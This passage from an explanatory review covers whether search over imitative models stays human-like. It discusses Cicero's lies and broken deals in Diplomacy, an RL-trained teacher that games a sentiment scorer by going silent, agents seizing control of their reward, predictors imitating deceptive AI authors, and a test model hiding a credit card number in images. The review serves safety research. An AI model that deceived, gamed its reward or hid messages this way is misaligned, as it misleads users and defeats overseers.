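Pure reinforcement learning agents predicted human play poorly. In Diplomacy, DORA, which learned from scratch, matched 29.1% of human orders, and HumanDNVI-NPU, which started from human data, matched 37.8%. In Go, agents trained by self-play matched 35 to 43% of professional moves, compared with 57.8% for the imitative model. These results support the claim that reinforcement learning for strength alone can lead far from human behaviour, even from a human starting point. They don't show how search compares with reinforcement learning that is also anchored to human play.

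### Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before each turn and are not bound by their promises. Meta's Cicero played this version. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero entered 40 online games against people who did not know that a program was taking part. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%.

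Cicero's messages came from an imitative language model trained on the dialogue of about 40,000 human games. To connect the messages with strategy, Bakhtin and colleagues had the model write each one on the basis of an *intent*, a list of the actions that the sender and the recipient would take. A turn worked as follows:

1. An imitative model predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far.
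2. A form of piKL adjusted the predictions, on the assumption that players want both to do well and to act as people usually do.
3. Cicero chose its own action by maximizing its expected value plus λ times the logarithm of the action's probability under the imitative model, with λ at 0.003.
4. For the recipient it chose, from actions that were likely or that would benefit that player, the one best for Cicero.
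5. The dialogue model wrote a message that fitted this plan, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or damaged Cicero's prospects.

Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message. Its own actions were only weakly anchored to human play. With rewards from 0 to 1, an action that people would choose a thousand times less often than another needed to be worth only 0.02 more for Cicero to choose both equally often. Cicero also learned its estimates of what actions were worth through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from human play, so it was not a purely imitative model with search added.

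Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled the dialogue so that Cicero would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The main safeguard was that messages reflected the action Cicero planned for the current turn. When experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations, 93% of Cicero's messages were consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was not given planned actions.

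Cicero's design allowed dishonesty in several ways. Cicero could promise something sincerely, then change its plan after receiving another message. An imitative model supplied its intents for later turns, so a long-term promise did not have to match the planner's eventual choice. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65% of them. Another filter removed messages that would lower the value of Cicero's planned action, such as one telling a player where Cicero was about to attack. This filter favours concealment even if every remaining message is true.

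Honesty could also take the dialogue model outside its training data, and would in some ways make a Diplomacy agent less human. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that people seldom announce a hostile plan truthfully, so an intent to attack sometimes put the model in a situation it had rarely seen.

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park and colleagues accuse Cicero of premeditated deception, broken deals and outright lies. In one game it made a commitment that, in their view, it never intended to keep. In another, playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After its servers failed for ten minutes, it explained its absence to a player with a story about a girlfriend. These examples show that Cicero's dialogue was sometimes false, but they don't establish how often this happened or whether planning caused it. The girlfriend story probably came from imitation, since a person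 in the training data could have written such a message truthfully and the planner reasoned only about moves on the board.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often players broke commitments in 24 games between Cicero and people, of which Cicero won 20. They automatically extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the orders that players gave. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another.

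However, Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per player, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. The totals per player are nearly the same. Counting commitments to both people and copies of Cicero, Cicero broke about 1.3 each time it played and each person broke about 1.4. The detector was also unreliable, because only about half of the cases it flagged were real and it couldn't recognize the betrayal of a general alliance, the kind of deal Park and colleagues say Cicero broke.

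The players themselves marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were very bad at spotting lies. Of the 162 human messages they marked, only five were lies according to the sender. They also knew that programs were playing and could usually identify them by the end of a game, so they may have been suspicious of programs in general.

Cicero's strength doesn't seem to have depended on manipulation. Its attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, about half as often as people's attempts to persuade one another. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another, communication made little difference to how much territory the copies gained.

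### From moves to values

Move matching mainly measures ordinary choices. Jacob and colleagues' accuracy figures have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so they could not show whether search had made a rare, terrible move much more common. Anchoring the search to the imitative model doesn't rule this out, because a large enough gain in estimated value can outweigh the penalty for departing from the model, and it also preserves the model's flaws.

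A more basic reason to be careful with the good results from chess and Go is that the scorer in these games estimates the chance of winning, which is what the players in the data wanted. The better move that search finds is therefore often the one a person would have played after more thought. A scorer that rewards users' approval has no such connection with what a thoughtful person would write. More search would make the output more flattering, even though a person who thought longer might flatter less. The games therefore support the hopeful view mainly for scorers that measure something the imitated people were trying to achieve.

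Even in chess, some human habits conflict with maximizing the chance of winning, such as resigning lost games out of respect for the opponent. On recorded games, Allie predicted resignation in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and in only 0.1% of those where they did not. A search that scored moves only by the chance of winning would give resignation no credit. Counting resignations with and without search would test whether this human convention survives.

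Search can also lead to positions that people rarely reach, where the imitative model may be less reliable. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested this by picking Maia or Leela at random to choose each of one side's moves against Stockfish. Maia's suggestions in these games still showed most of the human biases examined, but they did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela's did.

Cicero bears more directly on values, because its messages could be honest or dishonest and its training data contained both kinds. None of these studies isolated the effect of planning on its honesty. An experimenter could measure this effect by running the same dialogue model twice, once with actions and intents chosen by the planner and once with both drawn from the imitative model, and comparing the number of broken promises per player.

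## Whether unlikely outputs of a human-like model are still human-like

The limits on how far a search can drift are all relative to the imitative model it samples from. Best-of-1,000 sampling can make an output at most a thousand times as likely as it is under the model. But if the model already produces some act a thousand times as often as people do, the search could make that act a million times as common as it is among people. Researchers can check for such errors in chess by comparing the model's moves with records of human games, but no records exist for situations that have never arisen, where an imitative model's behaviour depends on how it generalizes.

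### What an imitator can't rule out

Suppose a model's training data shows a person reaching the same fork in a path 98 times and turning left every time. This doesn't rule out a right turn. If every frequency of right turns was equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives a right turn next time a probability of 1/(98 + 2), or 1%. But the person may never turn right, because that path leads off a cliff. A single sample from the model will almost always go left, while a search over 100 samples, using a scorer that ranks right turns higher, will go right 63% of the time.

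Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, build an argument on this kind of uncertainty. Their target is a common safeguard, which limits an agent's KL divergence from an imitative model. They use a pair of coins to show that an agent can stay close to the model without staying close to the person. One coin stands for a person who never chooses heads, and the other for an imitative model that chooses heads, say, 1% of the time. If an agent copies the model exactly, the divergences in nats are

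KL(person, model) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01

KL(agent, model) = 0

KL(agent, person) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/1) = ∞

Training makes KL(person, model) small, because the training penalty depends on the probability the model gave to what the person did. The penalty is large if the model gives almost no probability to something people do, but small if it gives a little probability to something they never do. If an act is absent from N comparable situations in the training data, giving it a probability of 1/N in each adds only about 1 nat to the total penalty. The data therefore do little to push the act's probability below about 1/N. A search that draws many more than N samples can find acts that the training data did almost nothing to exclude. In a completely new situation, N is zero, so the data provide no such constraint.

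Training in the opposite direction, on KL(model, person), would penalize the 1% without limit. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies this kind of learning and finds a statistical advantage in getting full feedback from the teacher instead of only seeing its actions. A program can give this feedback by reporting its probability for every action, but a person can't.

### How little a KL limit rules out

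Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealized imitator, ξ, that predicts a person's actions using Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no computer can carry out exactly. Every possible program is a hypothesis about the person. A program b bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, so simpler hypotheses count for more, and a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the person's actions well. The imitator acts according to the weighted average of all the hypotheses.

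Let U be the agent's goal, which plays the role of the scorer, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π, ξ) < ln 2 · [ K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d ]

Here ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 where the proof multiplies, which gives a valid but looser limit.) So if the goal is easy to specify and something easy to describe happens for the first time, an agent can pursue the goal almost perfectly without moving far from the imitator, however well the person behaved.

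The proof pairs each hypothesis about the person with a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues U. The second program is longer by at most Δ, the number of bits in the square brackets, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no evidence before E can change their relative weight. Summed over all hypotheses, the programs that switch to pursuing U therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E occurs. This means the imitator gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it, so the natural logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to the imitator's is at most Δ · ln 2.

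More data hardly helps, because the number of human actions observed doesn't appear in the limit. As the data grow, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a new length is itself a new event in a history, and some enormous lengths, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions. An agent could imitate people faithfully until such an event, then use up the divergence its designers allowed. Cohen and colleagues worry most about agents that could get the most reward by taking control of the reward from people.

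Total variation distance depends on the differences between probabilities, not on their ratios as the KL divergence does. If developers limit it instead of the KL divergence, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the stated goal, even if the imitation is perfect. The paper therefore doesn't conclude that developers should replace the KL divergence with another measure.

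The theorem is less alarming for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Even if all the necessary code fitted into 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, a search over whole outputs might need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (10³⁰¹) samples to find the behaviour. Step-by-step guidance isn't limited in this way. Choosing the best of 4 continuations for each of 500 blocks can make an output up to 4⁵⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, although the verifier would have to favour the right continuation at every block. Real language models aren't Solomonoff inductors, so experiments are needed to find out whether they give much probability to simple behaviour that people would avoid.

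### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to get positive replies from the student. A small sentiment classifier scored each reply between 0 and 1, and the teacher's total reward was the sum of these scores. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers fixed the total KL divergence that the teacher could accumulate in a conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

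With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which received a neutral reward of 0.5, and the empty turns left room for many such rewards. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its whole budget trying to silence the student, but had only moderate success.

Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, Mixtral tends to continue the pattern by itself, so further empty replies add almost no divergence. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budgets. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The divergence per token had halved, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have thought the teacher had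 moved closer to Mixtral.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the more heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

It is less clear that the silence was unlike anything in the training data. A budget of 10 nats lets the trained model always do something that Mixtral would do in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 teachers in the data repeatedly said nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the trained teacher's behavior differed more from the data than from Mixtral's behavior. But they did not measure this, and web pages also include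 blank templates and badly copied transcripts, so the silence may have been a fair imitation of web pages even if it was a poor imitation of teachers.

### The same distance by best-of-n

A search might not have produced the same result. Best-of-n reaches 10 nats when ln n − (n − 1)/n = 10, which takes about 60,000 samples, and 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion.

A trained policy and best-of-n search can behave very differently even at the same divergence from the model. Suppose that Mixtral on its own falls completely silent in one conversation out of ten million. A trained policy with a divergence of 10 nats could be silent in about 66% of conversations, because the KL divergence limits only an average and the policy can concentrate nearly all of its change in one strange behaviour. Best-of-60,000 could return a silent conversation at most 0.6% of the time, because it can't make any output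 more than 60,000 times as likely. But if Mixtral falls silent once in 22,000 conversations, the search has a 93% chance of drawing at least one silent conversation, and will return it if it scores highest.

The search would take little compute. Sixty thousand conversations of 256 tokens come to about 15 million tokens, and each reinforcement learning run already took at least 6 million training steps. To test whether selection alone leads to empty replies, a researcher could count them in the winning transcripts at 100, 1,000 and 60,000 samples.

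### When the likeliest author isn't a person

A search for superhuman work might also find outputs that aren't human-like, because a person is unlikely to have written such work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor that infers what sort of world and author would have produced the text it is given. The paper compares an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 with one in 2022. Brilliant people most likely played the 1990 game, whereas by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from an engine.

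A model trained on Carlson's raw data for players rated above 3000, with the engine accounts and rule-breakers left in, would likewise have learned that play at that level usually comes from a machine.

Suppose AIs wrote 1% of the texts of some kind, and one in a hundred AI texts reaches a certain standard, compared with one in a million human texts. By Bayes' rule, AIs wrote about 99% of the texts that reach it. If a prompt calls for that standard, or a search keeps only outputs that reach it, an accurate predictor's output shifts towards what AIs would write.

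Hubinger and colleagues expect writing by people, "even relatively rare/unlikely humans", to be fairly safe, but they don't extend this to writing by AIs. If a predictor is prompted for a complete solution to AI safety published a year from now, it might assign the highest probability to the author being a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers, and output what such an AI would write. Its advice could be bad even if the predictor weren't superintelligent, just as a human researcher who tried hard to say what a malign superintelligence would say would be a bad person to take advice from.

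They derive a limit on what one can safely request. Suppose the model gives a probability of one in a million to a malign AI that already exists and can fake whatever the prompt describes. If people would produce the requested result less than once in a million times, the malign AI is more likely to be the author. This applies the comparison between harmful and successful outputs, p/g, to the author instead of the text. Feeding results back into the prompt makes a malign author more likely still, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is less likely to be human work than the same research appearing after a year.

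This argument assumes that models reason about authorship, and the evidence Hubinger and colleagues offer is slight. One GPT-3.5 model ended an article on the future of AI with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." But OpenAI had fine-tuned that model, and the fine-tuning might have taught it to describe itself as an AI. An AI author also needn't be malign. If most of the excellent AI writing in the training data comes from helpful assistants, a model that infers an AI author may write like a helpful assistant.

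Developers could remove AI writing from the training data, but the filter would have to be nearly perfect, since a few surviving examples would teach the model that AIs sometimes write such texts. Hubinger and colleagues' simplest suggestion is to make less demanding requests. A developer would try a series of increasingly demanding requests, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves, because beyond that point more demanding requests make an AI author more likely without producing better work. For best-of-n, this means using the smallest n that suffices.

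Drawing more samples also adds risk if each has an independent chance of imitating a deceptive AI. If the model instead assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to such AIs existing, the samples are either all safe or all dangerous, and drawing more barely changes the risk.

### Bad results without bad intent

Selection can favour harmful behaviour even if no part of the model aims at it. For example, a company might promote the salespeople who sell the most. All of them are honest, but some forget the product's faults, and they sell more because their customers never hear about those faults. After several rounds of promotion, the sales department misleads customers, although nobody in it decided to lie.

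Best-of-n works the same way. A model might omit an awkward fact in one answer out of fifty, as a tired writer would. If readers prefer those answers, a search over 200 samples will return one 98% of the time. The system then misleads its readers almost every time, even though each omission is a human mistake. Removing any hidden aims from the model would not solve this, because the scorer would still reward the omission.

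Intent still matters because it affects how common the bad outputs are. A writer who wants to deceive will leave out awkward facts far more often than one who occasionally forgets them, and will leave out the most damaging ones. A model without such aims should therefore have a lower probability p of producing a bad output, and a search of limited size will find fewer serious deceptions. This advantage disappears with an unlimited search, since accidental versions of nearly any deception are among the model's possible outputs.

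### Conditioning as a form of optimization

A very selective search can get skilled behaviour out of a distribution that contains almost none. Someone who presses buttons at random for twenty minutes may have less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of beating the first serious opponent in a video game. If we could collect all possible random runs and keep only those that finish the game, the remaining runs would look like skilled play, and all of that skill would come from the selection. Conditioning on a sufficiently unlikely success therefore amounts to optimizing for it, and the harmlessness of the source is then only weak evidence that the selected samples are harmless.

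A learned model can also be unreliable in situations missing from its training data. Suppose we train a model on a million random runs of a game, none of which gets past the first opponent. The training penalty is then the same whatever the model predicts about the rest of the game. If a guided search forces the model into that part of the game, its predictions depend entirely on how the network happens to generalize. A guarantee that the model is accurate on average doesn't cover these cases, because they contribute almost nothing to the average.

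Models often generalize well in practice. Image generators produce convincing pictures of combinations that don't appear in their training data, which is some reason to trust a model's unusual outputs elsewhere. But it is easier to see whether a picture looks right than to notice that a long plan contains a motive its supposed human author would not have had.

The video game example also exaggerates the danger of best-of-n, which will never draw 10¹⁰⁰ samples. But searches that guide each step, or that feed the best outputs back into the prompt, can reach outputs as improbable as the winning game.

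### Rare in skill or rare in character

Low probability alone doesn't make an output inhuman. A twenty-step proof that a model completes once in a million attempts may consist entirely of steps that a competent person would take. It is rare because it requires a long run of good choices, which is what we mean by skill. A text can be just as improbable if nineteen of its sentences are predictable and the model would write the other one only once in a million times, perhaps because it is out of character.

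Selecting for skill need not affect character, because a search leaves a trait such as honesty unchanged if the trait is unrelated to the score. This is a strong reply to the worry about rare outputs, but it requires a scorer that rewards only the good steps. It is also uncertain whether skill and character remain independent among the highest-scoring outputs. The best human proof and the hundredth-best probably come from people with similar values, but the highest-scoring "proofs" of a theorem that no person can prove may mostly be invalid ones that the checker wrongly accepts.

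One rough guide is whether an output's improbability is concentrated in a few steps or spread over many. In the silent-teacher experiment, a few early replies accounted for most of the divergence and the rest added little, as if the model had switched to another kind of text. In skilful work, the improbability should be spread over many steps. The guide can mislead, because a model can also switch early to the harmless style of an expert, and the slant in a manipulative text could be spread evenly over hundreds of sentences.

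Most ordinary tasks need too little selection for this to matter much. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, 30 samples are usually enough, and best-of-30 returns an act with a prior probability of one in a million at most three times in 100,000. The developer has to trust the model's one-in-a-million behavior only when success is itself that rare.

Imitation with no search at all is the other extreme. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. This is consistent with the theorem about KL limits, where the danger comes from an optimizer that seeks out the imitator's doubtful outputs. An imitator could still face situations for which it has no examples. For example, nobody has data on what ordinary people would do if they suddenly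 gained total power over everyone else, and some might well use it badly.

### An imitator that asks for help

If the trouble comes from acts that an imitator can't rule out, one remedy is for it to act only when it is confident a person might do the same. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes such an imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

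For example, one hypothesis might predict that a diner will order steak 70% of the time and fish 30%. Another might predict that the diner will order steak 50% of the time, order fish 49%, and leave without paying 1%. The pessimistic imitator orders steak 50% of the time and fish 30%, never leaves without paying, and asks the diner the remaining 20% of the time.

A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every likelier hypothesis. Suppose the true description of the person is among the hypotheses and starts with weight w. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth never leaves the plausible set. As long as it stays there, the lowest probability in the set can't exceed the true one, so for every action

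imitator's probability ≤ person's probability

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use this to repair the KL limit. An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the person, and it can never do anything the person would certainly not do. The same inequality repairs the ceiling on best-of-n, because if a search draws n outputs from this imitator, no output becomes more than n times as likely as it would be from the person.

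The drawback is that someone has to answer the imitator's questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of a question falls towards zero, and that the cubes of these chances have a finite sum over all time. This guarantee is weak. If the chance at step t were t^(−0.34), the cubes would have a finite sum, but someone would still have to answer about 14,000 questions in the first million steps.

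The imitator did much better in a toy example, in which it learned how a travel agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered about half a million hypotheses, including the agent's true policy, as the theorem requires. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per simulation, on about 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation. Clients were programmed to quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, and none quit.

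Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities. They also accept that the approach would limit what a system can do, and aim for "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe. The imitator would ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations, where a developer would most want a superhuman answer.

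A developer can instead make the scorer pessimistic, by training it to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training worked much better with a KL penalty when the reward model was ordinary, but better without one when it was pessimistic. A good scorer may therefore reduce the need to stay close to the original model. But the comparison used win rates, which reveal little about rare and terrible answers.

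### Agreement among models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a related method that existing models can run. It requires several models, of which some number s are safe, though nobody needs to know which. The procedure picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and asks how probable every model finds that output. It accepts the output with probability

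(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

If three models assign probabilities of 1%, 1% and 40% to an output, and s is 2, the procedure accepts that output 7% of the time. If all three assign it 1%, the procedure always accepts it. After R rejections, the procedure returns no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, under any definition of "unsafe".

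A test of consensus sampling used three image sources. Two were the same safe model, and the third secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would have returned an encoded picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts, and it declined to return a picture 37% of the time with R at 1 and never with R at 4. The test was easy because the two safe sources agreed perfectly. With only 30 attempts, the true rate of encoded pictures could be as high as 12%.

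Separately trained language models may agree very little on the exact wording of a long answer. If so, the method would almost always return no answer. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a version that sometimes returns one of the rejected candidates on which the models came closest to agreeing. This makes the system more useful, but the extra answers are ones on which the models agreed too little for the original method to return them.

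Consensus sampling can't remove errors that the models share. If several models were trained on the same web pages and all give no reply once in 22,000 conversations, it will accept the empty reply as readily as an ordinary one.
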